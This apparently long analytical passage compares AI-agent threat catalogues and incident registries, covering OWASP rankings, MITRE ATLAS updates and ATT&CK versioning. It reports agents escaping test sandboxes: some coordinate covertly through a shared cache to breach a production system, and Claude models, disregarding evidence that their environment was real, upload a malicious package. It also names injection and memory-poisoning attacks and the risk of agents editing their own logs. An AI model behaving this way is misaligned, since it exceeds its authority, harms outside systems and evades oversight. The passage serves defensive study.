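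Across all 16 frameworks, threats from non-determinism (an agent's tendency to behave differently on the same input) averaged 1.231, close to the minimum of 1. At most 23% of those scores were above 1, or only about 12% if every higher score was a 3. Data leakage averaged 1.340. But only five of the 193 threats got no coverage from any framework, so an organisation that read all 16 would find something on nearly every threat.

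The list of threats is the weakest part of the study. Nguyen and colleagues described multi-agent systems in 86 chapters and used generative AI to look for threats in each component. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organised into 193 main items. The summary mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. They had not yet finished the fourth phase, in which they check each threat against published research.

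This affects the percentages in a few ways. Some items overlap, so a framework can gain or lose two points for the same problem. For example, one item covers tools that run invisibly across several kinds of interface, including inline suggestions, and another covers the same problem in inline suggestions alone. Other threats may be so unlikely that it was sensible to leave them out of a catalogue. The prompts also told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems, which put frameworks written for such systems at a disadvantage.

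If a better review removed 20 of the 193 items, OWASP's share could rise to as much as 73% (if it covered none of them) or fall to as little as 61% (if it covered all of them). The ranking of frameworks might stay the same, but decimal places in the scores mean very little. The study is more useful for deciding what to check. For example, a team could pick a low-scoring category and see whether its own catalogue covers it.

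An AI-generated list can still include threats that nobody has experienced yet, unlike a set of past incidents. Its items need the same kind of evidence label as catalogue entries.

### How much incidents count in OWASP's ranking

OWASP has tried to test whether the ranking in its other list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, reflects real events, which is a separate question from coverage. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, while the new edition, released on 3 August, combined their votes with incident data (OWASP, 2026).

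According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 (86%) of which had enough detail. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final score and the incidents one-quarter. OWASP chose these weights so that one noisy year of data wouldn't override the practitioners' collective judgement, but a wide gap between opinion and evidence could still move a risk up or down.

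If OWASP puts the vote and the incident data on the same scale and adds them, practitioners largely determine the order, because a risk that leads another by 10 points in the vote stays ahead unless it trails by more than 30 points in the incident data.

Prompt injection is the clearest example. It stayed first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it wouldn't have made the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. Excessive agency, in which an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Misinformation, which appears often in the incident data, moved from ninth to seventh.

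OWASP explains the low incident count for prompt injection this way: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, since vaccination can make a disease rare and still be necessary. But the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with few incidents. To support it, OWASP would need evidence such as the number of injections that companies block, or the results when someone removes the defences.

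The count could also be low because of how the data is collected and classified, even if prompt injections are common and successful. Many never get a CVE, so vulnerability databases are likely to miss them. A classifier may also file an injection under its effect, such as a data leak.

The records also don't measure harm very well. In its September announcement, OWASP cites research drawn from thousands of "real-world AI security incidents", but a vulnerability record often describes a flaw that someone fixed before any attacker used it. Unless OWASP weights records by severity, counting them treats such a flaw the same as a theft of millions of dollars.

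*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives independent reason to expect few documented injections. The paper, which combines the views of 23 experts on reporting agent compromises, notes that research on AI attacks is extensive but documented operational incidents are relatively few. Attackers mostly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise.

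All this concerns the LLM list. People use the agentic list for agents, and its order from ASI01 to ASI10 is not based on a comparable weighting by incidents. Goal hijack's lower number therefore doesn't mean that it is more common than memory poisoning.

### Agents that broke in without an attacker

This year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a harder test of whether events fit the catalogues. Pustozerova and colleagues cite them as cases of agents exceeding their intended limits and gaining unauthorised access to external systems.

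Globaia describes an OpenAI evaluation of how well agents can hack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each meant to be isolated in a sandbox. But the agents installed software from a shared repository that didn't keep their activity separate, and about 1,200 of them used its cache to exchange messages. They organised themselves and broke into a production system.

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its analysis, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

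Nobody hijacked these agents. The testers asked them to attack something, but not the systems they attacked, so the cases fall somewhere between obeying an instruction and ignoring its limits.

| Scheme | Nearest place for these cases | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions from NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incident and cybersecurity incident | Good, since one event can be both |
| Enkrypt AI's registry | "Safety failure", in which no adversary supplied the trigger | Good |
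| ATX-1 | Authority boundary violation | Good, since it covers agents that exceed their authority |
| OWASP's agentic list | Rogue agents (ASI10) | Reasonable, but the heading is broad |
| AATT | Sandbox escape (E5) | Covers the effect but not the cause |
| ATLAS and ATT&CK | A technique for each step | Covers the steps but assumes an attacker |

OSSASAI's threat model illustrates the gap in AATT. It defines five classes of adversary: untrusted senders, semi-trusted contacts, and adversaries on the network, on the local computer or in the supply chain. None of these classes covers an agent that breaks out on its own initiative, so an operator who worked through the list could protect the agent from others without considering what the agent itself might do.

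ATT&CK does better than its assumptions suggest, at least for the organisation whose system the agent entered. The victim's analysts see someone use a stolen password or publish a malicious package, and they have to respond in much the same way whether the intruder is a person or a program. ATT&CK's description is incomplete for the agent's operator, who is trying to prevent a repeat of the incident. There may be no criminal to block, and the fix may involve the test environment, the instructions or the model's training.

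This is one reason some researchers keep safety and security incidents apart. Pustozerova and colleagues define safety as protecting the outside world from the AI system, and security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders. A security report needs information about the attacker and the weakness they exploited, and fixing that weakness usually makes the system less vulnerable. A safety report needs to explain why the system failed as it did when nobody was attacking it.

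Separate databases for security and safety incidents would have a serious drawback, because investigators often don't know the cause at first. An agent that sends out private files may have misunderstood its task or followed a hidden instruction, and the two can look the same until someone examines the agent's context. If investigators have to file the case in one database immediately, their first guess determines who learns about it. Pustozerova and colleagues focus on security, but they accept that the same description of the agent could also work for safety incidents.

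Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping both kinds of case together and recording the cause in a field, which a curator can correct later without moving the record. This arrangement seems better, since people can still count the two kinds separately.

### What incident records leave out

Incident databases depend on someone deciding to publish. As Enkrypt AI writes, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their cases themselves, and a company that kept a similar case quiet would look safer in any count.

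MIT's *Incident Overview*, which sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, gives a similar warning about its own data. The public and subject experts submit those reports voluntarily, so the sample has some bias and the quality varies. A language model classifies the reports, and MIT reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement may not be very high for classifying attacks on agents, since Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders disagreed on more than a fifth of the attacks they had both recorded.

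Incident counts also lack a denominator, such as the number of users. Suppose one agent has 30 known incidents and a million users, and another has 10 incidents and 10,000 users. The first has more incidents, but only 3 per 100,000 users, compared with 100 for the second. Enkrypt AI says its registry provides no such base rates, so readers can't use it to estimate how likely a given agent is to have an incident.

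Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public dataset with 7,725 entries, according to its announcement on Hugging Face. It includes real breaches, but also disclosed vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and red-team findings. It also has an entry for each probe in the testing tool garak, although a probe is a test rather than an event. Users can filter the entries by category and quality tier, but quoting only the total overstates how often agents come to harm.

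Researchers use such totals. Pustozerova and colleagues, for example, used this dataset to identify the agent and security cases in a chart of rising AI incidents. Incidents may really be increasing, but the recorded number would also rise if more researchers were looking for flaws.

Enkrypt AI's registry sorts each record into one of four classes: attacks in the wild, safety failures, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. A separate field shows whether a real party suffered real consequences, because a demonstration can also do harm. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another, researchers confirmed that 11,908 credentials worked, and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace keys.

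Merging duplicates automatically can leave incident counts too low or too high. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* merges entries that share a CVE number, a source identifier or a web address, or that have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. This removes many repeated reports, but it would also merge separate attacks on different companies that exploited the same CVE. Merges can also chain together, so a round-up article that mentions two unrelated vulnerabilities could pull both into a single record. Two reports of one event would stay separate if they had different titles and no shared identifier.

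Enkrypt AI looks for duplicate records by comparing titles, quotations, sources and codenames, and a person then decides whether each suspected duplicate is real. This manual review is slower but safer, and it is more practical for a few hundred records than for thousands.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. An agent's context may last only as long as the task, so a hidden instruction can disappear with it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months but doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short, because an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time could finish after the first log entries have been deleted.

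A compromised agent may also be able to change its own logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting scheme can design an attack that leaves nothing reportable. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storage that resists tampering or at least reveals it. In practice, an agent shouldn't have permission to edit the record of what it did.

The law may not fill these gaps. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a compromise through a flaw such as EchoLeak counts only if it causes a kind of harm that the Act defines. Companies may also withhold reports for fear of exposing trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a better model. It has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, with rules that require identities to be removed from reports and protect the people who make them from punishment.

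### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues propose a preliminary set of fields for reports on compromised agents. They leave open which fields should be mandatory.

| Part of the report | Proposed fields |
|---|---|
| The agent and its actions over time | Messages between user and agent; reasoning text; origin and version of outside data; everything the agent read or wrote; autonomy by design; autonomy in practice |
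| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; available tools and their versions; tools actually used, with arguments and responses; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
| Other agents and components | Planned architecture; architecture actually used; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

Several fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. For example, a company may have designed its agent to ask for approval before every purchase, but a user may have switched the approvals off. If the report included only the design, readers might conclude that human approval had failed, when nobody had been asked. Likewise, readers need the list of calls as well as the list of available tools to distinguish what an attacker reached from what the attacker could have reached.

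The chain of delegation shows who an agent was acting for. In Shivaa's poisoned-memory scenario, the report should show whether the finance agent used its own account or an employee's permissions to approve the transfer, and which agent or person started the task. Without this information, an investigator could blame the employee whose name appears on the transfer.

Complete records also carry risks. The messages may contain customers' personal data, and a thief could use a stored authentication token to get into the same system again. An attacker might cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information in a report. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it publishes. A public report could give the types of tool and data, while investigators see the exact calls. Instead of a token, a record would usually need only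 an identifier that can't be used to log in.

The published categories must be broad enough that nobody can identify a company from an unusual combination of them, but specific enough to separate attacks that need different defences. A report that mentions only "prompt injection" protects the victim's identity but is of little use to a designer. Adding the delivery route, such as a web page or a saved memory, would often help without revealing who the victim was.

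None of the proposed fields records a catalogue code. To test catalogues, a registry would have to add the code, the catalogue's version and the coder's reason for choosing that code. It should also let the coder answer "no suitable entry", because requiring a code will make every incident appear to fit.

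## How catalogues are kept current

When a record is marked "no suitable entry", the catalogue's maintainers must decide whether the attack is new or another example of something they already list. Once they publish the result, everyone who built rules, tests or reports on the old version has to update them.

### How 14 agent techniques reached ATLAS

ATLAS got its first techniques written specifically for agents in autumn 2025. MITRE and Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open catalogue that Zenity maintains. They include context poisoning, changes to an agent's configuration, theft of the credentials stored in that configuration, and exfiltration through an agent's tools.

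*Contribute*, MITRE's guide for people who suggest ATT&CK entries, gives the fullest description of the usual route for a proposal. Contributors first search for existing entries that might cover the attack. They then tell MITRE which entries they checked, how the new behaviour differs, and where real attackers have used it. MITRE uses many proposals as extra evidence for existing entries, and it does not promise to answer every proposal.

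MITRE does not add behaviour to ATT&CK if it has been seen only in a laboratory or a red-team exercise. That rule would have excluded some of Zenity's techniques, such as context poisoning, which MITRE still labelled only "demonstrated" in February 2026. MITRE does accept such techniques into ATLAS. It introduced maturity labels there in the same release as Zenity's additions, so that users could tell these techniques from ones seen in real attacks.

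MITRE also renamed an existing entry in that release, from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", because products had moved from plugins to tools but the attack was much the same. Renaming an entry is usually better than adding a near-duplicate, since older reports that cite the entry's number still refer to the right entry.

The additions appeared in version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, which MITRE dates to September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and Gray Swan's coverage map both give October. The new version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, so Zenity's 14 additions were an eighth of the total.

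Users took longer to respond. About five months after the release, Gray Swan's products still directly covered fewer than half of the 14.

The first ATLAS update of 2026 added a second batch of five techniques. *MITRE Corporation*, a third-party profile, dates the update to January. A case study that Zenity contributed on the SesameOp backdoor inspired one of the five, a general technique called "AI Service API" (AML.T0096). SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service.

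### Measuring the delay

Neither Zenity nor MITRE gives a submission date for the 14 techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how long MITRE took to review them. Many of the attacks also have no single disclosure date, because the entries summarise several pieces of research.

The delay is easier to measure for the OpenClaw investigation. Researchers disclosed the four cases between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and MITRE published its report on 9 February, 6 to 15 days after the disclosures. The report was the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format that Cunningham and Dotter describe as a faster way to analyse major AI security events. The delay is probably close to the shortest MITRE can achieve, since its analysts chose the subject themselves and the researchers had already published the details.

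ATT&CK is slower to add incidents. Its October 2026 release added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. OWASP had already included what appears to be the same breach in its round-up for early 2026.

Part of any delay in publishing an entry comes from the release schedule. MITRE published version 19 of ATT&CK on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October, 168 days later. An entry reviewed and ready at a random point between those dates would have waited 84 days on average. With monthly releases, the average wait would be about 15 days.

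### Release schedules compared

| Catalogue | Releases | How changes get in |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Monthly since 2026, plus rapid reports | Submissions to MITRE and joint projects |
| ATT&CK | Every April and October, with small corrections between | Submissions with evidence of real attacks |
| OWASP's LLM list | Editions, most recently 2025 and 2026 | Practitioners' votes, with incident data since 2026 |
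| OWASP's agentic list | First edition in December 2025 | Public draft and consultation |
| SAF-MCP | Continuous | Pull requests, which are proposed edits to the project's files |
| Agent Threat Rules | Continuous | Pull requests, some drafted by AI |
| OSSASAI | Two in January 2026 and none after that by May | Issues, discussions and pull requests |

MITRE updated ATLAS in 18 of the 53 months from June 2021 to October 2025, with one gap of seven months in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter reported a change to monthly releases in May 2026, along with new forms for proposing techniques, mitigations and case studies.

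OWASP's consultations take time but let people outside the core team object. OWASP launched the public draft of its agentic list on a global call with guests from organisations including NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, then held a consultation before the final release.

Agent Threat Rules is at the other extreme, and its maintainers write in *Contribute* that other standards "need committees and months" while theirs produces new rules in hours. A language model analyses a new attack and drafts both the rule and its test cases. After people review the draft and the rule passes a precision test, every product that uses the rules receives the update.

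This process suits detection rules better than attack names, because a company can replace a poor rule next week, while a poor name stays in old reports for years. Updating rules quickly is still risky. A rule that flags harmless text would soon reach every user. If the same model writes a rule and its tests, both may also miss the same rewordings, and paraphrased attacks are already a weak point of these rules. The maintainers seem aware of this weakness, since they call reports of successful evasion the most valuable kind of contribution.

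OSSASAI's two releases in one month could suggest a busy project, but the second was largely a repair of the first. GenSecAI had also planned four other things for version 0.2.0:

- controls for systems of several agents
- better guidance on MCP servers
- controls for detecting memory poisoning
- more guidance on retrieval from document stores

All four topics were still listed as "Planned" for version 0.2.0 after GenSecAI had released that version. In May 2026, four months later, the project's version history showed no newer release, but that gap is too short to call the project abandoned. Two of the missing topics, memory poisoning and MCP, are among the attacks that researchers have studied most, so an operator who follows OSSASAI should get guidance on them elsewhere.

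GenSecAI also described a system for notifying other projects when the standard changes. This is a good idea for a mature standard, but this one has had so few releases that there has been little to announce.

### Revoked, deprecated and deleted

Maintainers also have to deal with entries that turn out to be wrong, too broad or out of date. MITRE handles these in three ways in ATT&CK:

- A **revoked** entry has a replacement.
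- A **deprecated** entry is no longer in use and has no replacement.
- A **deleted** entry is no longer in the data at all.

MITRE marks revoked and deprecated entries but keeps them in its data files, so programs can hide them from current lists and still look them up. For a revoked entry, the file also contains a "revoked-by" link, which MITRE's *Relationship Types* defines as pointing to a replacement of the same type.

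An incident report from 2019 might cite T1086, then MITRE's number for attackers' use of PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. In July 2020, MITRE reorganised 266 techniques into 156 parent techniques and 272 sub-techniques, according to *Framework versioning*, part of the documentation for Crosswalker, a tool for linking frameworks. PowerShell became T1059.001. A program that finds T1086 in the old report can follow the link to the new number and count the incident with recent PowerShell incidents.

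If MITRE had deprecated T1086 instead, the program would find no successor, but an analyst could still look up what the identifier meant. If MITRE had deleted it, the analyst would have to search old copies of ATT&CK, which would be slow but possible because MITRE's version history links to archived websites going back to October 2018.

Maintainers can also restore a deprecated entry instead of starting again. In October 2026, MITRE restored a deprecated technique for delivering malicious mobile apps. It had last included the technique in version 11, which version 12 replaced in October 2022.

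To copy this system, a small catalogue would need only a status field, a link to any replacement and a rule against reusing old codes. Agent Threat Rules already has a "deprecated" status for rules. GenSecAI has one for OSSASAI's implementation profiles, but its version history lists no such status for the attacks in AATT.

### The end of "Impair Defenses"

Even with ATT&CK's careful system, a change in April 2026 caused a good deal of work. The "Defense Evasion" tactic had grown to cover both hiding from security tools and switching them off, so MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. As part of the change, MITRE also broke up the technique "Impair Defenses" (T1562).

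| Before April 2026 | Afterwards | What a user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| T1562, Impair Defenses | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Replace the code |
| T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools | T1685 | Replace the code |
| T1562.006, Indicator Blocking | T1685 | Replace the code; the distinction disappears |
| T1562.004, on system firewalls | T1686, or T1686.003 for the Windows firewall | Choose between the general and the Windows entry |
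| T1211, Exploitation for Defense Evasion | T1211, Exploitation for Stealth, or T1687, Exploitation for Defense Impairment | Decide for each rule |
| TA0005, Defense Evasion | TA0005, Stealth, or TA0112, Defense Impairment | Decide for each rule |

The first two rows are easy because software can follow the links. For the last two, someone has to read each detection rule and decide whether it detects hiding or sabotage. Some techniques belong to both tactics, and a few moved to other tactics.

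The most serious problem is the reuse of TA0005. The code now covers fewer techniques than it did before the change, but a search for it still returns results, with no sign of an error. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains that each alert stores its own copy of the tactic's code and name, so remapping a rule affects only new alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about disabled antivirus software along with new ones that are only about hiding.

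A company that gets 30 alerts a month for disguised malware and 10 for disabled security tools would have seen 40 alerts under TA0005 on its dashboard before the change. After remapping, it would see 30, and a manager could conclude that attacks had fallen by a quarter. Elastic suggests searching for both codes to cover old and new alerts. This brings the count in the example back to 40, but the search would miss alerts for techniques that MITRE moved to other tactics.

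Elastic updated its prebuilt rules automatically, but customers had to manually update the rules they had written. Its rule editor no longer offers the older codes, so those customers can't stay on version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK for new rules. Test libraries had to change too. One commit, *first pass at updates for MITRE ATT&CK v19*, removed a 407-line page for T1562.006 from Atomic Red Team, an open collection of security tests.

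There is still a good argument for the split. An analyst who sees signs of hiding needs to investigate further, whereas a disabled security tool calls for immediate containment. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* makes this argument and notes that most technique codes stayed the same. MITRE published a crosswalk in two machine-readable formats. D3 Security, which sells security automation, expects well-organised teams to finish the work "in a sprint", usually a couple of weeks.

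### The two meanings of LLM03

OWASP's codes change meaning more openly, because each number is a rank. In the 2025 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, LLM03 referred to the supply chain. In the 2026 edition it refers to excessive agency, and the supply chain is now LLM04.

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure stayed in the first two places, so every code from LLM03 to LLM10 now refers to a different category. For example, LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it in 2026 as unbounded consumption, in which an application uses too much computing power or money.

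A database that stores only "LLM03" will therefore count last year's supply-chain findings together with this year's excessive-agency findings. No program can detect the mistake from the identifier alone, because LLM03 is valid in both editions. Storing the year too, as LLM03:2025 or LLM03:2026, solves the problem. For old records without a year, the date of the finding suggests which edition was used, though a tester may have kept using the 2025 list after August 2026.

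OWASP could keep its codes stable between editions by giving each risk a permanent code and publishing the rank separately. But a list that began with LLM07 would be harder to teach and remember. Users of the agentic list should add the year to every ASI code, as Agent Threat Rules does, before a second edition reorders them.

### Speed against stability

Frequent releases are most useful when attackers already use a technique that defenders can't yet name or look up. But users also have to check each release, and a company that follows both MITRE catalogues gets about 14 content releases a year, 12 of them from ATLAS.

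*Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) explains that people usually build tools and control mappings for one version of ATT&CK, so these go out of date as new versions appear. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers software that compares two versions. The Center's Mappings Editor can flag each mapping whose technique has a new code, name, description or set of mitigations, so a person can review only those mappings.

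In *Best Defense Is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (2024), the Center warns that "a version 8 defense may not protect against a version 12 adversary". This is true if the later version describes attacks that the defence wasn't designed for, but not if it only changes how attacks are classified. D3 Security points out, for example, that adversaries did not change their behaviour when the April split was made on April 28.

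Maintainers should schedule additions and reorganisations differently. A new entry doesn't affect existing records, so maintainers can add one every month. Splitting a tactic or renumbering a list does affect them, so maintainers should do it rarely, announce it early and publish a crosswalk. MITRE roughly followed this pattern for the April split, which it explained in March. Users can keep one version for their statistics and read the newer ones for warnings.

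Crosswalks between publishers are harder to keep current, because either side can change. NIST runs a programme that collects them, but according to Crosswalker, each submitter must maintain its own and no automatic check finds the stale ones. Even Crosswalker's own page is out of date, since it gives ATT&CK 16.1 as the current version in late 2025, although MITRE had replaced it that April.

### Duplicates, new names and mixed licences

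Having many small catalogues multiplies this work. Eight catalogues need 28 crosswalks if each links directly to every other (8 × 7 ÷ 2), but only seven if one serves as the central catalogue and the rest link to it. A central catalogue saves work mainly where the links state an exact relation, because vaguer links can't be chained.

Duplicates also appear within a single catalogue. To propose a mitigation for SAF-MCP, a contributor copies a template, takes the next available number and submits the files with a justification. OpenSSF's instructions for mitigations don't include ATT&CK's step of listing similar entries and explaining how the new one differs. That may be how SAF-MCP ended up with both "Behavioral Monitoring" and "Behavioural Monitoring". The numbering also has gaps. It runs from 1 to 48 without a 31, and the only later entry is SAF-M-74.

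SAF-MCP's change of name created another kind of duplicate. SAFE-T1702 and SAF-T1702 are the same attack, but a search for the new code won't find reports that use the old one. The digits stayed the same, so a programmer who knows about the change can write code that treats the two prefixes as equal.

New contributions to the mitigations now come under the Community Specification License 1.0. Anything contributed on or before 10 June 2026 stays under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, until the original contributors agree to the change or someone rewrites the text. A company that copies the whole list may therefore have to follow both licences.

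Agent Threat Rules uses the MIT licence and OSSASAI uses Apache 2.0. Both allow reuse under certain conditions, so they wouldn't prevent the catalogues from being merged, but someone would have to track where each passage came from.

When a catalogue is abandoned, products built on it can become obsolete. Crosswalker reports that this happened in banking after the FFIEC, a body of American financial regulators, retired its cybersecurity assessment tool in August 2025 instead of updating it. A volunteer project could end with much less notice. Large publishers worry about continuity too. In February 2026, MITRE formed an independent advisory council to support ATT&CK's long-term sustainability.

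### Merge them or keep them apart?

The main argument for merging catalogues is that it would save labour. Reviewers who now check similar entries for several publishers could check one entry properly. Users would have one set of codes, one changelog and fewer crosswalks, and the catalogue would be less likely to be abandoned if a single volunteer left. Small catalogues would gain most, because they have the fewest people to correct mistakes such as AATT's mismatched controls.

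The catalogues have different rules for good reasons. Merging ATLAS into ATT&CK would mean either dropping attacks that only researchers have carried out or giving up ATT&CK's rule that every technique must come from real intrusions. A single publisher can also need more than one list. OWASP's LLM list already covered excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe how quickly chatbots turned into agents that plan and act, and OWASP gave those agents a separate list. In September 2026, OWASP announced another document, the Agent Control Standard.

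Small lists are also good places to try out ideas. Zenity could collect agent techniques in its own matrix without waiting for MITRE, which could then adopt the ones it found useful. Requiring all such work to start inside ATLAS might have delayed it.

It is probably better to keep specialised lists but use the same name for an attack in all of them. OpenClaw's threat model takes a similar approach. Its maintainers promise to look at each submission within 48 hours. They check that the attack is feasible, give it a local threat ID and link it to an ATLAS technique. The local entry can describe OpenClaw's settings in detail, while the ATLAS code lets people compare the attack with those on other agents.

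Zenity continues to extend its matrix separately, so a technique that MITRE adopts can now have two entries that become inconsistent. Zenity could prevent this by marking each adopted entry as replaced and linking it to the ATLAS code, as ATT&CK does with revoked entries. Its matrix would then fully describe only the techniques that ATLAS doesn't yet have.
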